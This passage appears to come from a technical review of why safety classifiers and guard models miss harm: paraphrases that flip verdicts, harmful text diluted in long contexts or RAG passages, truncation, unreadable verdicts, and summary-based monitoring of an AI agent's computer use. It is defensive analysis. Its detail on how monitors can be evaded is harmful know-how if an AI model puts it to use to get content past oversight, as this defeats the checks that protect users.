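Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores, again without human labels. For a set with scores p₁ to pₙ, they calculated one target score t and adjusted the model to reduce

loss = (|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n.

The choice of training target matters a great deal because the target is computed from the model's own scores. Suppose five paraphrases of a hateful response score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95, where higher means safer. The model labels three of them unsafe, but the mean is 0.52, which counts as safe, so training towards the mean teaches the model to label all five safe.

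In the experiment, training towards the mean produced few flips but raised safety scores, until some models no longer scored any response as confidently unsafe. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a collection of responses with human safety labels, fell by 0.7% for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones. Training towards the median also lowered accuracy. A model that labels everything safe never flips, so a low flip rate is useful only if the model still detects harmful responses.

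The researchers' own method sets the target by converting the scores to log-odds and using their quartiles to determine which side has the longer tail. If a few paraphrases look unusually safe, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.25 in the example. If a few look unusually unsafe, it is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th. This method raised accuracy by about 2.5% on average.

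Training with the rule can still make a guard model overlook harm. Suppose two blunt paraphrases reveal the harm and score 0.10 and 0.30, where higher means safer, while three formal ones hide it and score 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The long tail is now on the unsafe side, so the rule sets the target at 0.90, and the model learns to score the blunt versions as safe too.

The paper reports that training reduced flips by about 58%, but that figure gives equal weight to three confidence ranges that contain very different numbers of responses. The reduction was smaller across all flagged responses, meaning those that scored below the 0.5 threshold. The share of these with a paraphrase that the model passed fell by about a third, from an average of 68% over the six models to 45%. The range across models was 59% to 80% before training and 34% to 65% afterwards. Among responses that the models had passed,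 the flip rate rose for five of the six.

The flip rate within a confidence range can fall even when no verdict changes. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, which makes a model more or less confident but never moves a score across 0.5. It still cut ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate in the ambiguous range from 50% to 3%, presumably because many stable responses moved into that range from the confident ranges.

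Pinneri and Louizos also tried styles absent from training, including legalese and pirate talk. The trained models still changed their verdict on at least one paraphrase for 17% to 37% of confidently unsafe responses. Formal editing can realistically produce legalese, though ordinary rewriting would rarely produce pirate talk.

### A simple model of repeated rewriting

Suppose each rewrite removes a flag with probability 0.10 and restores a missing flag with probability 0.05. If a share f of harmful posts has a flag before a rewrite, the share afterwards is

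0.90f + 0.05(1 − f) = 0.05 + 0.85f.

If every post starts with a flag, the share after n rewrites is

fₙ = 1/3 + (2/3) × 0.85ⁿ.

This gives 90% after one rewrite, 63% after five and 46% after ten. The share settles at one third, where each rewrite restores as many flags as it removes. The two probabilities are illustrative, since the published flip rates describe sets of paraphrases rather than single rewrites.

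The calculation assumes that all flagged posts have the same chance of losing their flags, regardless of what happened in earlier rewrites. In practice some posts are much more fragile than others. Suppose half the posts never lose their flags, while the other half lose them with probability 0.20 and regain them with probability 0.05:

| Rewrites | All posts equally fragile | Half the posts fragile |
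|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 63% | 69% |
| 10 | 46% | 62% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% |

The loss after one rewrite is the same in both cases, but after twenty it is 64% in one and 40% in the other. A test of single rewrites therefore can't predict the loss after many.

The verdict also leaves out information that affects the next step. A post just over the threshold is more likely to lose its flag than one far above it, although both are flagged. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) models repeated rewriting as a chain whose states are whole sentences. This is more realistic than using verdicts as the states, because a rewriting model that sees only the latest version responds to its words, not to a classifier's verdict.

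Repeated rewriting can also stop producing new text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had language models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. The versions soon alternated between two similar wordings, each resembling the version from two steps earlier. Similarity to that earlier version averaged 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, where 1 is an exact match. Polishing and translating text back and forth produced similar cycles, and switching between four models or four prompts did not break them.

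If a post ends up alternating between two wordings, a classifier with a fixed threshold may flag it permanently, clear it permanently, or switch between flagging and clearing it at every step. These cycles may be weaker in everyday use, because the experiment encouraged repetition by generating ten candidates at each step and keeping the most probable one.

### What happens to text in long chains

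In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) measured the toxicity of 20 human-written texts as they passed through chains of 50 rewrites, using six language models and five runs per text. Each chain's instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. Toxicity scores quickly converged near zero. Toxicity converged more strongly than sentiment, difficulty or length, and convergence was weaker for rephrasing than for the more open-ended tasks.

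But an automatic classifier measured the toxicity, so a falling score could mean that the text had become milder or that it was still hostile in words the classifier did not recognize. When the instruction was to rephrase, the spread of sentiment scores stayed roughly the same. Some hostility may have remained, but those scores also came from an automatic tool, so they don't settle the question.

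There is better evidence that rewriting can soften the text itself. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through 100 relays by Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, the model received only the latest version and an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent. After the last relay, the model rewrote the text once more for a human reader. One experiment used five posts about changing jobs, each expressing a different emotion, with 100 chains per post. A language model judged which emotion was dominant:

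| Original emotion | After 10 relays | After 100 relays | After the rewrite for a person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |

When a language model relayed messages repeatedly, disgust mostly turned into hope or anxiety within ten relays. Anger lasted much longer, but one rewrite for a human reader removed it more often than all 100 relays had. The audience named in the instruction can therefore matter more than the number of rewrites. Moderation systems that summarize angry messages for human reviewers could have this problem, though the test used only one language model and no harmful posts.

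Human participants also found the relayed texts less emotionally engaging than the originals, though more credible and polished. Of 26 details in a news article, an average of 8.8 survived 100 relays, with most of the losses in the first 20. Quotations and expressions of doubt were among the details most often lost. If a post quotes a threat to condemn it, losing the attribution could make the harmless post look like a threat.

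Rewriting can also reverse who did what. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng et al., 2025) includes a translation chain that began with a text about a lorry driver fined after stone slabs fell from the lorry onto a passing car. By the fiftieth round, the text described a bus that had received compensation after a rock struck it. The same kind of change to a report of an assault could turn the attacker into the victim.

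Chains that only rephrased English text also lost facts, even though the models were told to preserve the full meaning. In translation chains, reducing the randomness of the model's word choice almost to zero largely stopped the loss after two rounds, and stricter instructions also helped. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so larger ones might preserve more.

### Separating milder text from missed harm

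To tell these effects apart, people have to judge the rewritten posts as well as the originals. Suppose a classifier flags all of 100 harmful posts before ten rewrites and only 46 afterwards. Reviewers read the 54 posts that are no longer flagged and decide that 30 are no longer harmful. If the 46 flagged posts are all still harmful, the classifier catches 46 of the 70 remaining harmful posts, a recall of 66%. Only 24 of the 54 lost flags are classifier errors.

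None of these chain experiments compared human harm labels with a safety classifier's verdicts at each step. They show that rewriting can soften or distort text, while Pinneri and Louizos show that a verdict can change even when the meaning stays the same. How much each effect contributes to changes in verdicts over ten rewrites of harmful posts is unknown.

As with blurred images and transcripts, the label should be based on the version that people see. A classifier is therefore correct to pass a softened repost, but passing a softened summary is a false negative if the original threat reached its target.

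### Monitors that read summaries

Anthropic uses summaries, alongside ordinary classifiers, to monitor Claude when it operates a computer for a user. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe the system in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A language model first summarizes each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. It then summarizes hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, and assigns a level of harm that helps staff decide what to review. This second summary cites representative interactions so that reviewers can check the originals.

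Looking at many interactions together can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. Clicking a button on a website might be part of a software test or a scheme to defraud advertisers, and the wider pattern helps tell them apart. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions did not specifically mention.

Anthropic staff compared individual summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough. But if 1% of the interactions were harmful, a summarizer that omitted the harm every time could still score 99% for completeness. The sample included internal tests of harmful behaviour, so more than 1% of it may have been harmful, but Sumers and colleagues give no separate results for harmful interactions.

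Checks on the summaries of whole usage patterns had a related weakness. Reviewers read the summary first and opened the original interactions only if it suggested misuse. They would rarely have found harm that the summary left out, so any recall figure based on those reviews would be too high.

Even so, a summary can be easier to judge than the raw record. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested the same two-stage method on agents carrying out harmful tasks and found that it improved detection, especially when the monitor was the newer of two Claude models. This is probably because individual clicks and keystrokes reveal little about a task's purpose.

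A single threatening line in a long conversation is a harder case, because the summarizer may treat it as a minor detail. When Ghafouri and Ferrara combined five posts of different emotional intensity into one text, the strongest emotion fell from 6.85 to 2.51 on a 7-point scale over 100 relays. Their instruction asked only for the important parts, whereas Anthropic's summarizer is explicitly told to look for harm. Software that writes meeting notes or support tickets usually isn't, so a classifier that reads only its output may be more likely to miss a threatening line.

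## Why does the same content get a different verdict in a longer context or another format?

A classifier scores everything it receives, so harmless text around a harmful passage can change the verdict. In one set of tests, guard models caught 76% of harmful texts in inputs of 256 words, but only 25% when Wikipedia passages lengthened the inputs to 32,768 words. Changing the format can also cut off the harmful part before it reaches the classifier, or leave the classifier's answer in a form that the surrounding software can't read.

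### Harmless documents beside a harmful request

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for passages related to the user's question and pastes them into the prompt. If a guard model checks the finished prompt instead of the question alone, it has to find one request among a few pages of reference text.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much adding retrieved passages changes guard models' verdicts. The researchers collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets and used a keyword search to find the five most relevant English Wikipedia passages for each. Five guard models then judged every query with and without its passages. Three were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models, given the same instructions as Llama Guard.

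Adding the passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on average, with a range from 3% to 24%. In about 72% of these changes, the guard flagged the query alone but missed it among the passages. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, and about 90% of its changes were misses of this kind. Out of every 100 harmful queries, it therefore lost about 22 detections and gained about 2.

The researchers also tested the guards on answers. Eight language models answered the queries with the passages in context, producing 54,179 responses. The guards judged each response twice, once with the query alone and once with the query and its passages. On average, 8.4% of verdicts flipped, with a range from 5% to 15%. The responses had no safety labels, so the researchers checked 150 flips by hand and found that 64% were negative. That share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4, but the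 figures for individual guards are rough because each guard contributed only 30 flips.

A guard that was stable when judging queries could be unstable when judging responses, or the reverse. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable model on queries but the most stable of the three Llama Guards on responses. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable on queries and the least stable on responses.

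One passage was enough to cause most of the flips. When the smaller gpt-oss model judged responses, its flip rate was 12.4% with one passage and 15.5% with eight. But the damage can grow even when the flip rate stays steady. With one passage, 55% of Llama Guard 4's flips on queries were negative, so lost and gained detections nearly cancelled out, but with ten passages the negative share rose to 95%.

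The topic of the passages mattered less. Random Wikipedia passages also flipped verdicts on queries, less often than relevant passages for three of the models and more often for the other two. Retrieving passages by meaning instead of keywords lowered the flip rates, but many verdicts still flipped.

She and colleagues then tried 1,569 harmless queries, chosen because they sound alarming. The passages changed about 14% of these verdicts. Only a third of the changes made a correct verdict wrong, and most removed a false alarm. Encyclopedia text apparently pushes verdicts on queries towards "safe", whatever the query asks. If the text lowers all harm scores equally, a lower threshold would recover the lost detections, but the study compared labels, not scores, so it can't show whether this would work.

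Neither of the two remedies in the study helped much. Letting the larger gpt-oss model reason at length lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on queries and 1.5 on responses. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved passages reduced flips for three of the five models on queries and for all five on responses. But the share of negative flips on queries rose for four of the five, so a lower flip rate did not necessarily mean fewer missed queries.

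### A small harmful part in a long text

Suppose a probe scores every token, averages the scores and flags the text if the average is above zero. If 50 harmful tokens score +10 each and all the others score −2, the average over n tokens is

mean = (50 × 10 − 2 × (n − 50)) / n = 600/n − 2.

The probe's average score per token is +4 in a text of 100 tokens, −1.4 in 1,000 and −1.94 in 10,000. The probe flags the text only if it has fewer than 300 tokens, although the harmful tokens score the same in every case. This effect is called dilution.

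Guard models do not average token scores in this way, but their attention mechanism spreads a fixed total weight over all the tokens, so a longer text leaves less for each. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid short harmful and harmless texts among Wikipedia passages and tested 15 configurations of guard models at different total lengths. The table shows recall for six of them:

| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
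|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of this damage comes early. Llama Guard 3 had lost more than two fifths of its detections at 1,024 words, which is about two printed pages. Average results on the harmless texts barely changed: the guards passed about 1.3 percentage points more of them at the greatest length than at the shortest. (The paper's text gives this as a fall, but its detailed results average to a rise.)

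To test whether length alone caused the drop, the researchers also padded the context with copies of the harmful text. Recall fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% when the harmful text was placed among Wikipedia passages. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from diluting the harmful text with harmless text. The comparison is imperfect because repeating the harmful text also gives the classifier more chances to detect it.

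Chen and colleagues measured attention in six of the models. As the input grew 128-fold, the share of attention on the harmful text fell by a factor of three to five. In inputs of 8,192 words or more, these models detected 48% of the harmful texts. That share rose to 70% when the researchers hid everything except the harmful text, and fell to 24% when they instead showed the models an equal amount of random filler.

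Other kinds of filler had similar effects. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the six models' average recall fell by 41 percentage points when the filler was real chat conversations, 35 when it was source code and 33 when it was Chinese Wikipedia text. With chat filler, average recall was only 27% on the longest inputs, which is a bad sign for monitors that read whole chat logs. In prompts of 16,384 words, recall was also about 31 points higher when the harmful text was at the beginning or end than when it was in between.

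These losses are much larger than those She and colleagues found, where ten passages flipped only a few more verdicts than one did. But ten of their passages total only about 2,000 words, and their template put the query at the end, labeled "Question", which probably made it easier to find.

### Averages and maxima in Gemini's probes

Google's work on probes for Gemini gives the most detailed comparison of ways to combine token scores. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, because adding long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They tested the probes on prompts that contained whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The harmful ones, which asked for help with cyberattacks, were built in a similar way.

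The simplest design averages all the token scores. An attention probe gives more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important, but a long enough prompt still dilutes their scores. If each of 50 harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they have 98% of the weight in a 1,000-token prompt but about 5% in a 900,000-token prompt.

Another approach is to use the highest score anywhere in the text, which harmless tokens can't pull down. The researchers' MultiMax probe applies several learned scoring rules, called heads, takes the highest-scoring token under each and adds up the results. The design they selected for further experiments is a compromise. It computes attention-weighted averages over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest. These were the error rates:

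| How the probe combines token scores | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

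The two averaging probes did adequately on short prompts but missed nearly all the harmful content in long ones. The attention probe missed 88% of the long harmful prompts and flagged none of the long harmless ones, which contradicts the paper's description, at one point, of attention probes as flagging too much in long contexts.

Taking maxima almost eliminated the misses but could cause a flood of false alarms. A long text contains many tokens, and a single high score among them can be enough. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is

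1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ,

which is 0.01% for 100 tokens, 1% for 10,000 and 59% for 900,000. An error rate too small to notice in tests on short prompts can therefore make a probe useless on long ones.

The researchers set each probe's threshold on short prompts, with a heavy penalty for false alarms on ordinary traffic. The table shows the error rates when an operator keeps that threshold for much longer inputs. A new threshold might make some of these probes usable on long inputs, but the error rates alone don't show which.

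Prompted language models also varied on the long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the harmful ones. The cheaper Flash-Lite missed 55% of them, but 11% of the harmful short prompts.

Splitting a document into pieces carries the same risk as taking a maximum if one flagged piece is enough to flag the whole document. Chen and colleagues tried this on six guard models. For texts of 32,768 words, using 256-word pieces raised the average F1 score from 40 to 78, but the guards then flagged 45% of the harmless texts. With 64-word pieces, they flagged 75%. The false-positive rate might be higher on real documents, because the researchers had already discarded every Wikipedia passage that any of their filtering models flagged as unsafe.

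### Probes that coped with unfamiliar text

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) got much more encouraging results in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes read the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, but the test sets came from other sources and included doctors' reports, social media posts and conversations with software tools. The probes' average AUC was about 0.92, close to that of language models that use much more compute.

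This does not contradict the Gemini results, because the texts were short. The training examples averaged about 99 tokens, and the averages for the six test sets ranged from 23 to 804, at most about eight times the training average. Kramár and colleagues went from prompts of under 10,000 tokens to prompts approaching a million.

These tests also had a different target, which was whether a conversation was high-stakes. That often depends on the whole conversation, and probes that averaged over every token generally beat those that took a maximum. A threat may be confined to one line of a chat log, so taking a maximum may work better there. An operator therefore needs to know how the harm is likely to be spread through the text before choosing how to combine scores.

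Changes in style only slightly weakened the probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained on synthetic examples. A probe trained only on questions, for instance, still worked on third-person statements. Probes trained on a single tone, language or length also worked on the others, although the longest examples had only about 200 words.

Wang and colleagues, whose probes missed most harmful prompts from unfamiliar collections, were far more pessimistic than McKenzie and colleagues. The two teams' conclusions may differ because McKenzie and colleagues had removed training examples dominated by words that gave away the correct label. The McKenzie probe still depended somewhat on single words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but passed it once the team deleted "emergency".

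Their result may also look better on the chosen measure than it would in use. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers also removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets, which made the task easier. They recommend using such probes as a first filter ahead of a stronger model, where a false alarm only uses extra computing time.

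### Text that never reaches the classifier

A longer text can dilute the evidence of harm, and truncation can remove it altogether. Every model has a limit on the length of its input, and software often cuts off one end of longer texts. Many small text classifiers accept at most 512 tokens. If only the first 512 tokens of a 2,000-token post are kept, and a harmful sentence is equally likely to be anywhere in the post, the classifier receives only about a quarter of such sentences. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful sentences it receives would then have a recall of about 23%, and retraining it would hardly help.

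When a prompt is too long for a safety classifier, the verdict can depend on which end the software cuts. She et al. left Llama Guard 2 out of their tests with eight or more passages because most of those prompts exceeded its length limit. An operator's software might shorten such a prompt instead. Since the query comes last, cutting from the end would remove the harmful request and leave several Wikipedia passages, which the guard would correctly classify as safe. Cutting from the beginning would keep the request but could delete the guard's instructions.

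Truncation may have contributed to the losses that Chen and colleagues measured. ShieldGemma's underlying model, Gemma 2, has a limit of 8,192 tokens, and ShieldGemma flagged nothing at 16,384 words or more. But its recall was already below 7% at 4,096 words, before the text reached that limit, so dilution caused most of the loss.

The guards' average recall for harmful text at the very end of a prompt fell from 55% at 16,384 words to 31% at 32,768. This drop is a second clue that software may have cut off the ends of overlong prompts. But more of the guards' answers were unreadable at the longer length, which could also explain the drop, and the study does not separate the two causes.

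Converting a file to plain text can lose content in less obvious ways. A PDF mainly records where each character goes on the page, so the conversion software has to infer the reading order. On a two-column page, it may read straight across and mix the lines of a threat with the text beside it. A scanned PDF may contain only pictures of pages, and simple conversion then returns an empty text that a classifier is likely to pass. Software that converts web pages is usually designed to keep the main article and discard menus and advertisements, but it may also discard the comments, where much of the abuse is. The tests of guard models described above all used clean text, so they don't measure these losses.

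A mismatched conversation template is harder to notice than missing text, because the model still receives every word. Guard models are trained on conversations in a fixed layout, with markers that show where each turn begins and who is speaking. Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 use different markers. If an operator replaces one with the other and keeps the old template, the new model may treat the markers as ordinary text and fail to distinguish the speakers.

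The template's instructions also determine which part of a conversation the guard assesses. She and colleagues used instructions that limit the assessment to the user's last message. If someone sends a harmful request and then adds "in Spanish, please" as a separate message, a guard that follows these instructions strictly judges only the harmless addition. If the software joined both messages into one before the check, the guard would judge the request too. It is unclear how often such mismatches change verdicts in practice, because neither this study nor *LongGuard* deliberately tested the wrong template.

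### Answers that the software cannot read

A guard model outputs its verdict as text, and a program called a parser converts that text into a label or score. If the text is empty or in the wrong format, the parser can't extract a verdict. Some parsers then return a default value, which the rest of the system processes as a real verdict.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked three reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to rate the risk of 100 prompts from 0 to 1 and reply with only a number. Such models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning counts towards the output limit. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of the three returned a valid score in 100 trials, because they used all 16 tokens on reasoning and left the visible answer empty. With a limit of 500 tokens, the same models returned valid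 scores for 99% to 100% of the prompts and separated harmful from harmless ones perfectly.

The change from failure to success is abrupt. For o3 on simple harmless prompts, Leong fitted this curve to the share of valid answers at a limit of T tokens:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.173 × (T − 46))).

It gives 15% at 36 tokens, 50% at 46 and 90% at 59. An operator who trims the limit slightly to save money could lose most of the scores. The right limit depends on the model and the instructions, so these numbers can't be used to set it for other systems.

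In an earlier screening of 31 models at the 16-token limit, 12 seemed to rate every input as extremely dangerous, including harmless ones, because the parser was turning empty answers into a score of 1.0. Leong had first suspected the way companies trained the models. When Leong reran nine of the 12 with at least 200 tokens, their average score for harmless prompts was 0.

A parser can also find a number that isn't a score. Two harmless prompts in the same project received ratings of 5.0 and 1945.0 on the scale from 0 to 1. The second may have been a year that the model mentioned in its answer.

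Unreadable answers also occur without such a tight limit. In tests by She and colleagues, the smaller gpt-oss model ran out of tokens before giving a verdict in about 20% of cases when allowed to reason at length. McKenzie and colleagues asked models to reason before classifying a conversation, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model gave invalid answers 77% of the time. Their main method avoided this by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to two preset answers, so it didn't have to interpret free text.

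Long inputs can also make a guard's answers unreadable. In Chen and colleagues' tests at 32,768 words, four of the guard configurations gave unreadable answers for 6.5% to 39.7% of inputs, with WildGuard the worst. The researchers counted every unreadable answer as an error, so part of WildGuard's fall to 0.1% recall reflects missing verdicts rather than wrong ones. In a deployed system, the effect of a missing verdict would depend on how the parser handles it by default.

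Suppose a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and then stops returning a score for 20% of items, harmful and harmless alike. If the default is "safe", recall falls to 72%. If it is "unsafe", recall rises to 92%, but the false positive rate jumps to about 21%. Leong's parser made the second kind of error, and the paper mentions the first only as a hypothetical. Moderators would soon notice 20 times as many false alarms, whereas a "safe" default would slightly reduce their workload. Recording missing scores as failures, rather than as "safe" or "unsafe", would expose either problem.

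## Why do operators fail to notice, and what can unlabelled traffic show?

Harmful items are usually so rare that a classifier can start missing most of them while the totals on an operator's dashboard barely change. The classifier's scores on unlabelled traffic can show that something has changed, especially when a processing step also affects harmless items, but on their own they can't show whether the classifier is missing more harmful items.

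### What the usual indicators miss

Take the classifier from the bell-curve example, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and let it screen a million items, of which 0.1% are harmful. A new processing step then lowers the harmful scores by two standard deviations, and recall falls to 23%. The operator would see roughly this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Items flagged | 10,890 | 10,220 |
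| Harmless items flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Share of flagged items that are harmful | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| Share of known harm found before a user report | 99.8% | 93.7% |
| Harmful items missed (not on the dashboard) | 100 | 770 |

The number of flags falls by only 6%, because most flags were false alarms, which the damage doesn't affect. Lower traffic over a weekend could easily cause a drop of the same size.

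Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, falls by nearly three quarters, so a team that reviews its flags carefully has a real chance of noticing. But precision would fall just as much if users had posted about three quarters less harmful content, and the team would probably prefer that explanation. The fall is also much smaller when the new step affects only a little of the traffic. If it affects 5%, precision falls from 8.3% to 8.0%.

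Appeals are even less useful. People appeal when a platform removes something they posted, so successful appeals come mainly from the 9,990 harmless items, and that number hasn't changed. The sender of a missed threat has nothing to appeal, so total appeals may even fall slightly, which looks like an improvement.

Some platforms publish the share of harmful posts they found before any user reported them. If users report 2% of the harm that the classifier misses, as assumed in the table, a platform that found only 23% of all harm could truthfully announce that it found 94% of known harm first. If nobody reports posts, as in a private group whose members all want the harmful pictures, the figure stays at 100% no matter how much the classifier misses.

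Mean confidence has the same weakness as flag volume. Confidence in a yes-or-no verdict runs from 0.5 to 1, so if only the 0.1% of items that are harmful change, the average over all traffic can fall by at most 0.0005. Mean confidence can mislead even when harm is common. In the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, half the comments were toxic. Average confidence stayed fairly high while calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) grew from 6.1% to 26.9%. At the strongest drift, only 36% of the high-confidence verdicts were correct. Calibration error would have given operators a clear warning, but they need labels to calculate it.

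### How retraining can preserve the blind spot

Retraining a classifier on recent traffic can help it adapt to changes in that traffic, depending on where the labels come from. If moderators label only flagged items, the new training data in the example contains the 230 harmful items that the classifier still catches and none of the 770 that it misses.

Those 230 are also an unrepresentative sample, because they are the items whose evidence survived the damage, such as threats in which the speech recognizer kept the word "kill". Threats in which it wrote "call" instead are missing from the data, so the new model gets better at detecting what the old model could already detect but has no chance to learn that the rest of the sentence is threatening too.

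A team that also needs harmless examples may take them from unflagged traffic, because nearly all of it is harmless. This puts the 770 missed items into the training data labelled as harmless, and the model learns to pass them. About one in 1,285 of the unflagged items is harmful, so a spot check of 100 labels would have less than a one-in-ten chance of finding one.

The evaluation can go wrong in the same way. If the test set contains only items that the existing classifier flagged, that classifier has 100% recall by construction, and a retrained version will probably score close to that. The team may then release the new version because it tested well, even though it still misses the same kinds of items as the old one.

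### Comparing score distributions

Every item gets a score, whether or not anyone ever labels it, so a team can compare this week's scores with those from a period when the system worked well. A common way to do so is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. Let F(x) be the share of items that score x or less. Then

D = the largest value of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)| over all x.

Suppose 97% of items used to score 0.3 or less, and 92% do now. If the gap is no larger at any other score, D is 0.05. D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

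Rare harm makes D very small. At a prevalence of 0.1%,

F(x) = 0.999 × F_harmless(x) + 0.001 × F_harmful(x),

so if only the harmful scores change, D cannot exceed 0.001, even if every harmful item drops from the top of the scale to the bottom. With n scores in each sample, the standard test raises an alarm at the 5% level when D is greater than about 1.36 × √(2/n). For a D of 0.001 to reach that level, n has to be about 3.7 million. The fall in the example moves the harmful curve by at most 0.68, which makes D 0.00068 and raises n to about 7.9 million.

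A large platform has that many scores, but a test this sensitive also reacts to everything else that changes one message in a thousand, such as a football final or the start of the school holidays. The operator would get alarms constantly and have no way to tell which one mattered.

A shift is much easier to detect when the processing step changes harmless scores as well. Suppose a new codec lowers all scores for voice messages by half a standard deviation. Among voice messages alone, D is about 0.2 and reaches the alarm level with roughly 95 scores per sample. If voice messages make up 2% of the platform's traffic and the team looks only at the pooled scores, D is 0.004 and the team needs about 240,000 scores per sample.

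So it helps to keep separate windows of scores for each channel, meaning each combination of factors that could affect processing, such as file type, language and app version. Counting flags per channel may be enough. In the codec example, flags on voice messages fall by 71%, while flags across the whole platform fall by just over 1%.

A team that tests 200 separate windows at the 5% level can expect about ten false alarms in every round. Separate windows also don't help when only harmful items are damaged, as when a recognizer garbles only unusual words, because harm is generally rare within each channel too. Nor does D show whether a shift makes the classifier worse. If the codec had lowered only the harmless scores, D would have been practically the same, but recall would not have changed and the classifier would have raised fewer false alarms.

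### A test on four safety classifiers

Leong tested this kind of monitoring on two small text classifiers and two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 altered ones. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed sample from the start of the stream and raised an alarm when D exceeded a level that streams without change had rarely reached.

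The monitor detected the change in 86.8% of 800 runs. With windows of 100 scores, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the change on average. Leong counted a detection only if the monitor raised no alarm before the change and none on a matching stream without a change. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on all 800 altered streams, so the failures were false alarms rather than missed changes.

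Three of the five kinds of alteration represented attacks, and the other two were closer to benign degradation. The monitor detected 85% of the switches to paraphrased prompts and 93% of the switches to prompts rewritten in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English. The number of paraphrased prompts it needed to detect a switch ranged from 28 for one of the small models to 86 for ShieldGemma. In Leong's manual checks, 14% to 30% of the texts were refusals from the model that was supposed to rewrite the prompts, which may have made the switch easier or harder to detect.

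These results are far better than an operator should expect, because the test streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In ordinary traffic, only a tiny share of items is harmful before or after a processing change. Leong warns that the test measures how well the monitor detects a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

An accident in the experiment illustrates the difference. One set of altered prompts placed harmful passages inside long harmless texts, but the software cut every text off after 1,000 characters, which completely removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 texts. The monitor still detected a change in the traffic in 89% of runs, because long texts scored differently from short prompts. The detection was correct, but operators could not have told from the scores that the classifier had never received most of the harmful passages.

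A simulation with one classifier better shows what happens when only part of the traffic changes. The KS monitor caught at least 80% of cases only once about 20% of the items had changed. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, reached that detection rate with 4% of items changed, after about 930 items. Even 4% is 40 times the prevalence in the example above.

Varied traffic caused a different problem by raising the false alarm rate. Leong calibrated the monitor on one collection of harmless prompts, then ran it on a mixture that also contained harmless code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture brought it down to 2.6%, so a team should set its alarm level with real traffic rather than a uniform test set. With CUSUM, the false alarm rate approached 100% in one run but hardly changed in another,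 and Leong did not find out why.

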